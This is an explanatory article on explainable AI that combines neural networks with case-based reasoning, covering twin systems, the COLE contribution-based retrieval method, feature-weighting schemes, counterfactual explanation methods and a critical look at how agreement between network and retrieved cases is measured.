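# Explaining neural network decisions with retrieved cases: twin systems and networks that retrieve and adapt cases internally

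## Neural networks, case-based reasoning and two ways to combine them

A neural network is a program that learns from examples to turn an input, such as a photograph or a patient's record, into an answer, such as a label or a number. Its answers are often accurate but hard to explain, because the network stores what it has learned as a large set of numerical weights. One approach in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is to show people a few past examples that resemble the input and whose answers they already know. Estate agents do much the same when they justify a valuation by pointing to similar houses that sold nearby.

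The idea comes from case-based reasoning (CBR), a branch of AI in which a program solves a new problem by finding similar past cases and reusing their solutions. Researchers have combined CBR with neural networks in two main ways. In a twin system, the network answers alone, and a separate case-based program then looks for past cases that explain the answer. A network with internal retrieval compares the new problem with past cases as a step in computing its answer.

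### How a network reaches an answer

A network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a non-linear function. During training, an algorithm compares the network's outputs with known answers and adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

The simplest networks have an input layer, a hidden layer and an output layer. The numbers that the hidden layer computes are the latent features of the input. Networks for images have more layers. The early ones turn the grid of pixels into maps of local patterns, and a later one condenses these maps into a single list of latent features. The layers that produce this list make up the feature extractor. *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning* (Kenny and Keane, 2019) used lists of 128 or 1,000 latent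 features per image in its experiments with image classifiers.

If the output layer comes directly after the latent features, the last step is simple arithmetic. For each class, the network computes

score = h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + … + hₙwₙ + b

where h₁ to hₙ are the latent features, w₁ to wₙ are the weights that connect them to that class, and b is the bias. Each product, such as h₁w₁, is one feature's contribution to the score. A function named SoftMax then converts the scores of all the classes into positive numbers that add up to one, and the class with the largest number is the prediction. A network that estimates a price has a single output in place of the class scores.

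Anyone with access to the network can see which latent features raised the score. It is harder to tell what the 73rd latent feature of a photograph represents or how the pixels produced it. The textbook chapter *Methods Overview* points out that a single prediction can involve millions of multiplications, which is too many for a person to follow. A table of house data is a little easier to interpret because its input features have names, but floorspace still affects the predicted price through the hidden layer.

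An ordinary network compresses its training examples into weights and does not use the examples themselves when it makes a prediction.

### Reasoning from stored cases

A case-based program keeps its examples. The simplest method is k-nearest neighbour (k-NN), which measures the distance from a new input, called the query, to every stored case and takes the k closest. For a classification, it returns the most common label among them. For a quantity such as a price, it can return the average of their values. k-NN does almost all its computation when the query arrives, which is why computer scientists call such methods lazy learners and neural networks eager learners.

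k-NN covers only part of what CBR researchers have in mind. The standard account comes from Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, who described a cycle of four steps:

1. Retrieve the most similar case or cases.
2. Reuse their information to propose a solution.
3. Revise the proposal after testing it, for instance in the real world or before a teacher.
4. Retain whatever is likely to help with later problems.

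Aamodt and Plaza give the example of a physician whose patient reminds him of someone he treated two weeks earlier. He uses the earlier diagnosis and treatment to decide on the new one. The reminder is useful only if it is based on important symptoms and not, say, on hair colour. They also expected a typical case to have some internal structure, and a typical CBR system to adapt an old solution to its new setting. A row of numbers with a class label has little such structure, but much of the work that combines CBR with neural networks uses these rows as cases. The CBR half of Kenny and Keane's twins also retrieves cases without adapting them.

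The hair-colour problem returns in k-NN as the problem of feature weights. Kenny and Keane use the example of a program that predicts house prices, where location should count for more than floorspace because it matters more to the price. A common way to build this in is to multiply each squared difference by a weight:

distance = √(w₁(x₁ − q₁)² + … + wₙ(xₙ − qₙ)²)

Here x is a stored case, q is the query, and each w is now the importance of a feature in the search. Suppose a query house scores 9 out of 10 for location and 5 out of 10 for floorspace. House A scores 9 for location and 8 for floorspace, and house B scores 7 and 5. With both weights at 1, B is nearer, at a distance of 2 against 3 for A. If the location weight rises to 4, the distance to B becomes 4 while the distance to A stays at 3, so A becomes the nearest neighbour. The user would then see a different house and probably a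 different price. The quality of an explanation that consists of retrieved cases therefore depends on the weights used to retrieve them.

### One query through both designs

In a twin system, the network first computes a price from the query house's features. A second routine then works out how much the features counted in that calculation and uses the result in a k-NN search over the network's training houses. (Kenny and Keane's method runs the search on feature contributions.) The search returns the nearest houses with their sale prices, so the user can see that similar houses sold for about the predicted price. Retrieving these cases has no effect on the prediction, because the network has already computed the price when the search begins.

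With internal retrieval, a feature extractor converts the query house into latent features, which the network compares with those of stored houses. Some designs instead compare them with prototypes, learned reference points that represent typical examples or parts of examples. Each comparison gives a case activation, a number for how strongly a stored case responds to the query. The network computes the price from these activations and the cases' prices, as in NN-kNN, a network that performs nearest-neighbour prediction in its own layers. A further stage may adapt a retrieved price, for example to allow for a bedroom that the stored house lacks. Because the network uses the cases to compute the price, deleting a strongly activated house can change the result.

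Many other programs contain both a network and a case base, so the term "twin" needs a tighter definition. In their survey *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, Keane and Kenny (2019) require the network and the CBR system to run as separate modules on the same data. The network must pass some description of what it has learned, usually feature weights, to the k-NN search. The network does all the predicting and the CBR system all the explaining. This excludes pipelines in which a network prepares features for a CBR program that makes the prediction.

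Keane and Kenny acknowledge that the explanation works only if the network is reasonably accurate and the extracted weights match the function it computes. The retrieved neighbours must also bear a fairly simple relation to the query, and the user must know enough about the domain to see that relation. For example, someone who has never compared house prices would learn little from a list of similar houses.

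### Justifying an answer and showing its computation

The kind of explanation that cases can provide depends on where they enter the system. Researchers apply post-hoc methods to a model after training. Interpretability by design means choosing, before training, a type of model whose workings or predictions people can understand. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) draws a closely related distinction between transparency, which concerns how the model works, and post-hoc explanation, which concerns what else we can learn from the model.

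Twin systems give post hoc explanations, while networks that retrieve cases internally are interpretable by design, though usually for individual predictions and not for the model as a whole. *Methods Overview* gives the example of a k-NN-like image classifier. Showing the k most similar images fully explains its prediction, because their labels determine it. In a network with internal retrieval, the retrieved cases can explain the step from comparison to answer just as fully, but they don't explain the feature extractor, which is still a stack of ordinary layers and determines which cases count as similar.

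CBR researchers make a related distinction between transparency and justification. In *Evaluating CBR Explanation Capabilities*, Gates and Leake define transparency as understanding how the system produced its answer, and justification as understanding why the answer is a good one. An explanation can provide one without the other. A seller who wonders whether a valuation is fair wants evidence about the market, and three comparable sales may be enough even if the network reached its figure in some other way. An engineer who suspects that the network is relying on a quirk in the data needs to know how it reached the figure.

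Kenny and Keane place their twins "much closer to justification than transparency", though at the end of their image experiments they write that twins potentially provide transparency as well. The first description fits the design better. The search uses information extracted from the network, so a twin gives some evidence about how the network computed its answer, but the amount depends on the quality of the extraction, and the neighbours took no part in the computation.

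Researchers disagree about whether justification is enough. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) argue that for high-stakes decisions people should use interpretable models wherever possible instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. They also use the example of estate agents. One agent names a price without explanation, and another says only that the roof and the backyard determined it. The agent they favour presents the comparable properties and explains how the comparisons led to the price. A twin system is more like a fourth agent, not in their example, who settles on a price by instinct and then finds suitable comparables in the files. Even if the comparables are excellent, the client cannot tell from them alone whether the instinct was sound. If they suggest a different price, it is unclear whether the valuation or the choice of comparables is at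 fault. Rudin and colleagues raise this problem about post-hoc explanation models in general. They also have a stake in the argument, since Rudin and Chen had earlier helped to build a well-known network that classifies images by comparing their parts with prototypes.

Post-hoc methods do have the practical advantage that they can explain an existing network without changing its predictions, whereas internal retrieval requires building and training a different network. Lipton also cautioned that his division was not absolute, and some post-hoc techniques examine a model's internal parts.

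### From pipelines to twins and built-in cases

CBR grew out of Roger Schank's work on human memory and reminding. According to Aamodt and Plaza, the first CBR program was Janet Kolodner's CYRUS of 1983, which answered questions about the travels and meetings of former US Secretary of State Cyrus Vance. Proposals to combine CBR with neural networks followed in 1989.

The early hybrids were built mainly to solve a task, with explanation as a side issue. Reategui, Campbell and Leão (1997) built a medical diagnosis system in which a neural network generated hypotheses that guided the search for cases. In Kenny and Keane's terms this is a pipeline, because neither part was meant to explain the other.

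Keane and Kenny date the first true twins to 1999, when two groups developed the idea independently. Shin and Park, in South Korea, paired a network with a case-based program and said that the network would provide accuracy and the cases would provide explanations. In one of their methods, they set an input feature to zero, measured how much the network's prediction changed, and averaged the change over the training data to get that feature's weight. Shin and colleagues (2000) extended the tests to standard datasets and found that weighted k-NN did better than unweighted k-NN. In Los Angeles, Caruana and colleagues (1999) proposed explaining the predictions of a network that predicted deaths from pneumonia by using the past patients whose latent features were closest to the new patient's. They reported neither detailed results nor trials with users.

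The South Korean weights were mostly global, so a feature had the same importance for every query. Nugent and Cunningham (2005), in Ireland, calculated separate weights for each query. They made many slightly altered copies of the query, ran these through the network, and fitted a simple linear model to the outputs. They used the model's coefficients as weights in the case search. LIME, a widely used explanation method from 2016, also fits a linear model around a single query, and Keane and Kenny complain that its creators did not cite the Irish work.

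That complaint was part of a larger one that the literature was scattered. For their survey, Keane and Kenny checked 1,102 search results, kept 379 papers for closer inspection and read 90 in full. Only 34 of the 90 described true twins, and these covered 21 distinct systems. The count depends on their strict definition of a twin, and most of the papers that failed it described pipelines. More troubling, fewer than five of the papers they examined had adequately tested with users whether cases made a model easier to interpret.

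By then other researchers had started to put the cases inside the network. Li and colleagues (2017) and Chen and colleagues (2018) built image classifiers around learned prototypes to make after-the-fact explanation unnecessary. Leake and Crandall went further in *On Bringing Case-Based Reasoning Methodology to Deep Learning* (2020), proposing that the CBR cycle shape the design of deep networks, with learned components for retrieval, reuse, revision and retention. Most of their colleagues were doing the reverse, using deep learning to improve parts of CBR systems.

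Their paper is a research agenda and reports no experiments, but it identifies the hard parts. Retention is difficult because retraining a network after every new case would take too much computation. Adaptation might work on a retrieved solution or at some point deeper in the network. Leake and Crandall also considered networks that adapt their own first answer without consulting cases, but concluded that the full benefits of CBR, including explainability, require cases. This line of work continues. *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* (2025) cites a model by Gould and Toni from the same year that uses case-based reasoning from end to end.

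## How a twin system finds cases that explain a network's answer

As in the house example, the cases that a k-NN search returns depend on how it measures distance. *A Review and Empirical Evaluation of Feature Weighting Methods*, by Wettschereck, Aha and Mohri, cites several studies in which k-NN's performance was highly sensitive to the distance measure. Most research on twins has therefore focused on how to find out from the network which features mattered and build that into the distance measure.

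### What counts as a twin

Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *Twin Systems for DeepCBR*, revised the definition of a twin system, which now has five parts:

1. Two techniques: the system combines a neural network, shallow or deep, with a CBR technique, usually k-NN, in order to be both accurate and interpretable.
2. Separate modules: the network and the CBR technique run independently, side by side.
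3. Common dataset: both work on the same data.
4. Functionality mapping: some description of what the network has learned enters the retrieval step of the CBR module, its adaptation step, or both. The description may consist of feature weights, feature importances or the network's predictions.
5. Division of labour: the network supplies the predictions, and the CBR module explains them with factual, counterfactual or semi-factual cases.

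A factual case is an ordinary retrieved neighbour. A counterfactual case shows a change to the query that would alter the network's answer, and a semi-factual case shows a change that would not.

The definitions of functionality mapping and division of labour used to be narrower. Keane and Kenny (2019), in *The Twin-System Approach as One Generic Solution for XAI*, required feature weights, allowed their use only in retrieval, and mentioned only example cases as explanations. The revision admits methods that take only answers from the network. Keane and colleagues made the change to accommodate their own newer methods, and the label "twin system" now covers programs that have rather little in common.

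### One set of weights for every query

Most of the South Korean twins used global weights. The weighted distance formula for these is the same as in the house example, except that it uses the absolute value of each weight. Some extraction methods produce negative weights, which would make two cases count as closer the more they differed on those features.

Kenny and Keane tested three ways to obtain global weights. One was sensitivity, the South Korean method that sets a feature to zero. This can be a problem for features that are never zero in practice, such as a house's floorspace, because the network's output for a house with no floorspace may have little to do with how it prices real houses.

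Perturbation makes smaller changes, shifting a feature up and then down by a set amount. The program adds the two absolute changes in the prediction and averages the total over the training cases. Kenny and Keane set the shift at 20%, as earlier work had suggested, and wrote their own formula because nobody had tried the method in a twin of this kind.

The third method, connection weights, comes from Olden and Jackson (2002) and needs no training cases at all. In a network with one hidden layer, an input feature reaches the output through every hidden unit. The program multiplies the two weights along each route and adds the products:

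R = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₘbₘ

where aₖ is the weight from the feature to hidden unit k, and bₖ is the weight from that unit to the output. If a feature has two routes, with weights of 2 and 3 on one and 4 and −1 on the other, the products are 6 and −4, and R is 2. An older method by Garson uses absolute values and so misses the fact that the two routes largely cancel. But R ignores the non-linear function inside each hidden unit, so it includes routes through units that are inactive for the query. It also wasn't designed for SoftMax outputs, and Kenny and Keane could apply it only to datasets with two classes.

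According to Keane and Kenny, the South Korean group also tried formulas named activity, relevance and saliency. Sensitivity and activity seemed to do best, but the conclusions differed between datasets. Biswas and colleagues later converted the network into a graph of AND and OR conditions, took the weights from the graph, and reported better results than other methods on several new problems.

All these methods assume that a feature matters equally for every query, which is often false. Off-street parking may add a lot to the price of a city flat and nothing to the price of a farmhouse. A global weight averages the two effects, so it is too low for the flat and too high for the farmhouse.

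### Weights that depend on the query

Park and colleagues, from the same South Korean group, found in 2004 that local weights, which change with the query, did markedly better than global ones. However, they had trained their network to produce the weights instead of predictions. Keane and Kenny do not count their system as a true twin, because it cannot explain an ordinary network after the fact.

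Nugent and Cunningham developed a linear model, using a blood-alcohol dataset, whose coefficients can serve directly as weights in the distance formula. Fitting it requires only the network's outputs for altered copies of the query, so the method works with any kind of model. Kenny and Keane ran it with the code library for LIME. The coefficients describe the network's behaviour close to the query, but the search applies them to every stored case, including distant ones where the network may respond to the same features quite differently.

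Bayrak and Bach (2023), in *A Twin XCBR System Using Supportive and Contrastive Explanations*, gave each class its own feature weights. The weights are SHAP values, which divide a prediction among the features by measuring what each one adds in different combinations with the others. The program keeps a separate case base for each class, with its own similarity measure. When a query arrives, every case base returns its most similar cases, and the program selects the one with the highest similarity score. It presents this case as support if the case belongs to the class that the network predicted, and as a contrast if it belongs to another class. The user also sees the features sorted by their importance and by how much the query and the selected case differ on them.

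Experts can adjust the similarity measures or add features. In a depression-screening example, Bayrak and Bach added a feature that counts how many of a student's questionnaire answers match those expected from someone with depression. Their design picks a winning case by score, but scores from differently weighted case bases may not be comparable. The program also labels the winning score a "confidence score", though it measures the case's similarity to the query, not the network's confidence in its answer.

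### Searching on contributions

The method that Kenny and Keane proposed themselves is named Contributions Oriented Local Explanations (COLE). Its premise is that the best basis for choosing cases is how much each feature contributed to the network's decision. In a linear model, a feature with a large weight contributes nothing if its value is zero, and a large value contributes little if the weight is tiny. COLE works as follows:

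1. Run every training case through the network and record the predicted class.
2. Compute how much each feature contributed to the score of that class, and store the results as the case's contribution vector.
3. Compute the query's contribution vector for its own predicted class in the same way.
4. Run ordinary, unweighted k-NN on the contribution vectors.
5. Show the user the original cases that belong to the nearest vectors.

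A network with a single yes-or-no output has only one score, so the program can skip choosing a class. If the latent features feed directly into a linear output layer, the program can calculate the contributions in steps 2 and 3 exactly by multiplying each latent feature by its weight for the predicted class (hᵢwᵢ).

For example, a network with two latent features might put a query and two stored cases, P and R, in the same class. The features' weights for that class are 3 and 0.1.

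| Item | Latent features | Contributions | Distance to query by latent features | Distance to query by contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | (1, 1) | (3, 0.1) | – | – |
| Case P | (1, 0.2) | (3, 0.02) | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| Case R | (0.7, 1) | (2.1, 0.1) | 0.3 | 0.9 |

A search on latent features, like the one Caruana and colleagues proposed for pneumonia patients, would return R, whereas COLE returns P. P differs from the query mainly in the second feature, which hardly affects the score, while R differs in the feature that produces nearly all of it. With no bias, the scores are 3.1 for the query, 3.02 for P and 2.2 for R, so P's score is also the closest to the query's.

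A weighted k-NN search would have given the same result here. When the output layer is linear and all the items fall in one class, COLE gives the same distances as a k-NN search weighted by the squares of the class weights, in this case 9 and 0.01. COLE has an advantage in networks with further layers, where a feature's effect depends on the values of the other features. For example, two flats may each have one parking space that adds far more to one predicted price than to the other. Unlike a search with global weights, COLE gives the two flats different contributions for parking. In such networks, COLE also differs from the linear model fitted around the query, because it computes each stored case's contributions at that case's own position.

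Two houses with different features can have similar contributions, so COLE may retrieve a house that looks unlike the query. The user may then need to see the contributions to understand why COLE chose it. Cases with many features are even harder to compare, and Keane and Kenny suggest that when cases have more than 30 features, a program might show only the five most predictive.

Keane and colleagues write that the method finds neighbours that the network puts in the same class as the query for similar reasons. It usually will, but the distance measure does not guarantee this. The vector for a stored case that the network puts in a different class holds contributions to that other class's score, and these numbers may happen to resemble the query's.

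### Estimating contributions through several layers

When hidden layers lie between the features and the output, no fixed weight connects a feature to a class. Kenny and Keane dealt with this by estimating the contributions directly. They used three existing methods, all of which researchers had developed to show which inputs affect a network's output:

- Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the class score among the units of the layer below, in proportion to how much each one fed into it, and repeats the division layer by layer until it reaches the features.
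- Integrated gradients moves from a reference input to the actual input in small steps, averages how steeply the score responds to each feature along the way, and multiplies the average by the feature's total change.
- DeepLIFT compares the activation of each unit with its activation for a reference input and passes the difference in the score back through the layers, according to how much each unit's difference accounts for it.

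Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT both depend on the choice of reference. Kenny and Keane used a black reference point for integrated gradients and a reference activation of zero for DeepLIFT. With a reference of zero and a single linear layer, both methods give hᵢwᵢ, so the multiplication above is a special case of them. In the tests on tabular data, the DeepLIFT version of COLE agreed with the network slightly more often on average than the other two versions.

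DEEL's *COLE*, a documentation page for the Xplique software library, describes a ready-made version of COLE that accepts many kinds of network and many ways to estimate contributions. By default, it multiplies each feature by the gradient of the class score, meaning the rate at which the score changes with that feature. For a single linear layer, the gradient is just the weight, so this again gives hᵢwᵢ. The page says the original paper showed that this variant was best, but the 2019 experiments did not include it, and DeepLIFT had the highest average in those experiments.

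For images, Kenny and Keane searched on latent features instead of pixels. Most of their classifiers had three convolutional layers, which detect local patterns, followed by three fully connected layers, in which every unit receives input from the whole previous layer. The latent features came from the first fully connected layer. Because more layers lay between these features and the class scores, the program used DeepLIFT to trace the predicted class's score back to them. In another test, they used InceptionResNetV2, a pretrained network of 572 layers, as a fixed feature extractor and trained a small network on its output. The contributions in that test cover only the small network.

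### Showing where a feature appears in an image

Retrieved images can make an odd answer easier to understand. One of the classifiers labelled a handwritten 6 as a 0, and the search returned three training images labelled 0 that looked much like a 6. Kenny and Keane take this to mean that the mistake was reasonable, given the network's training data.

Feature activation maps show the user which part of the picture mattered, something a row of similar images cannot do. They are heat maps laid over the query and the retrieved images. To make one, the program first picks the latent feature that contributed most to the classification. It then takes the output of the last convolutional layer, a stack of small grids that each record where in the image a certain pattern occurs. It multiplies every value in the stack by the weight that connects it to the chosen feature, adds the results through the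 depth of the stack to get a single grid, and enlarges this grid to the size of the image. The calculation resembles that of class activation maps, an earlier technique that highlights the regions that matter for a whole class rather than a single feature that mattered for one query.

For a handwritten 4, the maps highlighted the gap across the top of the digit in the query and its three neighbours. The nearest stored image from a different class was a 9, where a stroke closes that gap. The maps for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, also marked a consistent feature across the query and the retrieved images. Keane and Kenny conclude that the user then understands the main reason for the classification "with assurance".

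That claim is too strong, because the map covers one latent feature out of 128 or 1,000, and even the largest contribution may be a small part of the score. People also described the highlighted area as a gap. The network has no such label, and the feature might respond to something else there. Still, a user who sees the same area highlighted in all four images learns something that the images alone would not show. The doctoral thesis *Explaining Artificial Neural Networks With Post-Hoc Explanation-By-Example* (2022) extended the approach with a method that focuses on specific parts of the explanations in twin systems.

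### Running times

COLE does most of its computation before any query arrives. Kenny and Keane timed it on a MacBook Pro with a 2.9 GHz Intel Core i5 processor and 16 GB of memory. Computing the contributions took about 40 seconds for Connect-4, a dataset of 67,557 board positions with 126 features each. It took about 6,613 seconds, or an hour and 50 minutes, for the 60,000 images of CIFAR-10, with 1,000 latent features each.

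The program has to do this only once for a given network and case base. After that, computing the contributions for a new query took less than 30 seconds, and the search took less than 0.05 seconds. The 30-second limit is puzzling because the batch figures come to about a tenth of a second per image, though set-up time may explain part of the difference. These times are for a 2019 laptop and are no reason to reject the method for datasets of this size.

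### Cases that would change the answer

Keane and colleagues illustrate the other kinds of explanation with a farmer whose network predicts 23 tons of grass for the coming week. A factual explanation would be that a week two years earlier, with similar weather and fertiliser use, yielded 22.5 tons. If the farmer asks why the figure is not higher, a counterfactual explanation might be that twice the fertiliser would raise the yield to 28 tons. On a farm where extra fertiliser makes no difference, a semi-factual explanation would be that the yield would still be 23 tons even with twice as much, which might discourage the farmer from polluting the land for no benefit.

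Anyone can check such a counterfactual by running the network on the altered input, which is an advantage over a list of neighbours. But this tests only what the network predicts, not how the grass would grow. If the network has learned a correlation between fertiliser and yield that isn't causal, the advice to the farmer may be wrong even though the counterfactual correctly describes the network's behaviour.

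The idea of looking beyond the nearest neighbour is older than these methods. Keane and Kenny describe how Nugent and colleagues selected *a fortiori* cases, which are stored cases near the decision boundary, where the network's answer changes. For instance, a program could explain why a driver is probably over the alcohol limit by showing someone who had drunk less and was still over it. Such a case may be more persuasive than a closer match, and the program only has to retrieve it.

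The newer methods construct cases. They change the description of the query until the network's answer changes or almost changes, whereas ordinary CBR adapts the old solution.

Native Guide, by Delaney and colleagues (2021), does this for time series such as heart recordings. It first retrieves the query's nearest unlike neighbour, the closest stored series with a different class. It then uses class activation mapping to find the stretch of the series that most influenced the network's output, or a technique such as SHAP if it has no access to the network's internals. Finally, it changes a continuous stretch of the query, using the neighbour as a guide. Changing a single section of the curve might thus turn a normal heartbeat into an abnormal one. Keane and colleagues report that Native Guide produced plausible counterfactuals on several time-series datasets, while standard methods that search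 by numerical optimisation often did not. They attribute the difference to Native Guide's starting from a real series.

Keane and Smyth (2020) designed a method for tables of data that uses nothing from the network except its predictions. It first searches the case base for pairs of cases that belong to different classes but differ in at most two features. Given a query, it finds the nearest case that belongs to such a pair. It then copies the values of the differing features from the other member of the pair into the query.

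Suppose a network refuses a loan to a 40-year-old with an income of 30,000 and debts of 12,000. The nearest paired case is a refused 44-year-old with an income of 31,000 and debts of 12,000. The other applicant in that pair got the loan and is identical except for having debts of 6,000. The method therefore changes the 40-year-old's debts to 6,000, leaves the age and income alone, and runs the network again to see whether it now grants the loan.

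Every value in the constructed case comes from real data, which Keane and colleagues say guarantees that no individual value is implausible. The combination of values may still be implausible, because a value that is normal for the stored applicant may be very unusual for someone with the query's other features. Keane and colleagues concede that a method with so little information from the network is "getting by" and will always be approximate. The limit of two differences has some support from Förster and colleagues (2020), who found that people preferred counterfactuals with two or three changed features.

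Indirect evidence also suggests that the constructed cases are realistic. Temraz and colleagues (2021) used the Keane and Smyth method to construct over 2,500 extra cases of unusual weather from records of grass growth on more than 6,000 Irish dairy farms for 2013 to 2016. Adding these cases to the data made predictions for 2018, a year with a very hot summer, significantly more accurate in the disrupted months. Cases from an optimisation method did not bring a similar improvement. Cases that were nothing like real farms would probably not have helped, although a case can be useful for training without being a good explanation.

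Kenny and Keane (2021) built PIECE (Plausible Exceptionality-Based Contrastive Explanations) to produce counterfactuals and semi-factuals for images by changing their latent features. Suppose the network mistakes a handwritten 8 for a 3. PIECE estimates how each latent feature is distributed among the training images of 8s. Many latent features are zero for many images, so it uses a hurdle model, which treats the chance of a zero separately from the size of the nonzero values. It then finds the query's features that would be exceptional for an 8 and, starting with the most improbable, changes them one at a time to the values expected for an 8.

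The network's answer eventually switches from 3 to 8, and the altered features at that point give the counterfactual. The last version before the switch gives the semi-factual, which is the most altered image that the network still classifies as a 3.

The altered features are only a list of numbers, so PIECE turns them into an image using a generative adversarial network, a type of network trained to produce realistic images. The user sees a synthetic image, and the stored cases contribute only their statistics. An earlier version used k-NN to find the training image closest to the altered features, and Keane and colleagues note that this would still work. The user would then see a real example, though it would probably match the altered features less exactly.

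## How well a twin's cases match the network's decision

The cases that a k-NN search retrieves have known labels, so the search also produces a prediction. If it retrieves three dogs for a photograph that the network classified as a cat, the user will doubt either the network or the explanation. In *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning*, Kenny and Keane measure agreement, the fraction of test inputs on which the network and k-NN make the same prediction. This measure ignores the correct label, so if the network classifies a fox as a dog, retrieving dogs still counts as agreement.

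### How the agreement test works

Kenny and Keane wanted agreement between k-NN and the network to depend as far as possible on the feature weights. They chose datasets that had many features and on which unweighted k-NN was fairly inaccurate, trained a more accurate network, and gave k-NN the weights they extracted from the network. If the weights are good, k-NN's predictions should then match the network's more often. They noted that this does not test whether the cases make good explanations.

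They also removed from the case base every training case that the network misclassified. Suppose the network classifies a husky, labelled "dog", as a wolf. This husky may be the nearest neighbour of a later query that the network also classifies as a wolf. k-NN would then answer "dog", which would count as a disagreement between the twin and the network even though the network put both pictures in the same class. After the removal, every remaining label matches the network's prediction for that case. With one neighbour per query, agreement is therefore the share of queries that the network puts in the same class as their nearest neighbour.

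Leaving out misclassified cases is sensible when comparing weighting methods, but a twin in everyday use would probably keep the husky, and the user might learn a lot from seeing it. Kenny and Keane repeated both their experiments with the misclassified cases included. Agreement fell overall, though they do not say by how much, and the ranking of the weighting methods hardly changed.

### Results on tables and images

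The first experiment used networks with one hidden layer on seven well-known datasets. The number of neighbours ranged from 1 to 10, depending on the dataset.

| Dataset | Classes | Features | Unweighted k-NN | Perturbation | Sensitivity | Local linear model | COLE with DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect-4 | More than two | 126 | 0.812 | 0.861 | 0.849 | 0.834 | 1.000 |
| Thyroid Disease | More than two | 21 | 0.988 | 0.974 | 0.985 | 0.983 | 1.000 |
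| Nursery | More than two | 27 | 0.790 | 0.943 | 0.966 | 0.878 | 1.000 |
| Adult Census | Two | 16 | 0.987 | 0.991 | 0.982 | 0.990 | 0.991 |
| Credit Default | Two | 24 | 0.971 | 0.987 | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.990 |
| Bank Marketing | Two | 127 | 0.936 | 0.939 | 0.964 | 0.934 | 0.967 |
| Breast Cancer | Two | 30 | 0.895 | 0.947 | 0.877 | 0.930 | 0.983 |
| Mean | | | 0.911 | 0.949 | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.990 |

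The other two versions of COLE averaged 0.987 with integrated gradients and 0.979 with layer-wise relevance propagation. Connection weights averaged 0.954, but only over the four two-class datasets, where unweighted k-NN already reached 0.947.

In Kenny and Keane's results, contributions did well, but local weighting in general did not. Nugent and Cunningham's local linear model, which also uses local weights, scored lower on average than the global methods perturbation and sensitivity. Kenny and Keane's conclusion that local weights do better on average than global ones is therefore broader than their results support. On Thyroid Disease, all three of the other weighting methods in the table did worse than using no weights.

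Some of the gaps between methods are tiny. The Breast Cancer scores move in steps of about 0.0175, which suggests a test set of about 57 patients, so DeepLIFT's lead over integrated gradients (0.983 against 0.965) amounts to one patient. Kenny and Keane also used a single training/test split for each dataset, chosen to be hard for unweighted k-NN, rather than cross-validation. They mention comparable results on five datasets where the network predicts a quantity, but do not give the figures.

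In the second experiment, the baseline searched on the latent features of images, and COLE searched on the contributions of those features.

| Images | Latent features | Search on latent features | COLE with DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 128 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| MNIST-Fashion (clothing) | 128 | 0.952 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 0.811 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 0.783 | 1.000 |
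| CIFAR-10, pretrained extractor | 1,000 | 0.705 | 0.984 |
| Mean | | 0.849 | 0.996 |

The baseline's scores get worse as the task gets harder, while COLE's barely change. Kenny and Keane think fine-tuning the pretrained network on CIFAR-10 would probably have brought both scores in the last row closer to 1.

They published further tests in the journal *Knowledge-Based Systems* in 2021. According to Keane and colleagues, the two papers together cover classification and regression with a variety of networks, and searching on contributions consistently produced good factual explanations. They also consider the CBR system's close mimicry of the network "credible evidence" that it has captured the network's decision process. If it has, a twin would offer much more than justification.

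### The predicted class is already in the vectors

Oddly, COLE with DeepLIFT improved agreement more on the tabular datasets with more than two classes than on those with two. Mean agreement rose from 0.863 to 1.000 on the three multi-class datasets and from 0.947 to 0.983 on the four two-class datasets. Kenny and Keane suggest that the extra weights in a SoftMax layer may separate the classes more sharply, since the methods that estimate contributions use those weights.

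A simpler explanation, which they do not discuss, is that the network's prediction helps determine the numbers in the vector before the k-NN search begins. A network with several class scores has a separate row of contributions for each class, and COLE keeps only the row for the predicted class.

A small example, not taken from the paper, shows the effect. A network has two latent features, no bias, and weights of (2, 1) for class A and (1, 2) for class B.

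| Item | Latent features | Score for A | Score for B | Prediction | Contribution vector | Distance to query by latent features | Distance to query by contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | (1.05, 0.95) | 3.05 | 2.95 | A | (2.10, 0.95) | – | – |
| Case y | (0.95, 1.05) | 2.95 | 3.05 | B | (0.95, 2.10) | 0.14 | 1.63 |
| Case z | (1.40, 0.90) | 3.70 | 3.20 | A | (2.80, 0.90) | 0.35 | 0.70 |

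Case y is the nearest to the query when distance is measured on latent features. The two are almost identical, and both are close to the network's decision boundary. When distance is measured on contributions, y is more than twice as far from the query as z, so COLE returns z, which counts as agreement between the twin and the network.

Case y moved away from the query because the program switched from the row of weights for class A to the row for B when it computed y's contributions. If it had used the row for A, y's vector would be (1.90, 1.05), only 0.22 from the query's, and y would again be the nearest case. Whether z is the better explanation is debatable. Case z supports the network's answer, but a user who saw only z would not learn that the network put a nearly identical case in the other class.

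Taken to its limit, the same idea gives a twin that ignores the features and picks a random training case from those that the network puts in the predicted class. With the misclassified cases removed, the label of that case always equals the prediction, so agreement would be 1.000 on every dataset. Perfect agreement is therefore possible even when the choice of cases is worthless, as when the user is shown a random cat to explain a prediction of "cat".

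COLE's choices may still have value, and the predicted class may not explain its whole lead. The class information does not guarantee a perfect score. On Thyroid Disease, COLE with layer-wise relevance propagation scored 0.983, below unweighted k-NN, presumably because contributions to different classes can resemble each other. The better evidence for COLE comes from the two-class datasets, where the networks had a single output and so there was no row to choose. COLE with DeepLIFT still came first on three of these datasets and tied for first on the fourth, though the improvement was much smaller. Even in those tests, some of the agreement follows from the arithmetic. In a linear layer, the contributions add up to the score (less the bias), so cases with very similar vectors must also have similar scores.

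Kenny and Keane suggest that SoftMax may always be the best choice of output, even with two classes. That advice looks risky because, given the row switch, adding a second row to a two-class network could raise agreement without improving any retrieved case. A fairer test would compute every stored case's contributions to the query's predicted class, so that they are comparable, and would include the random same-class twin as a baseline.

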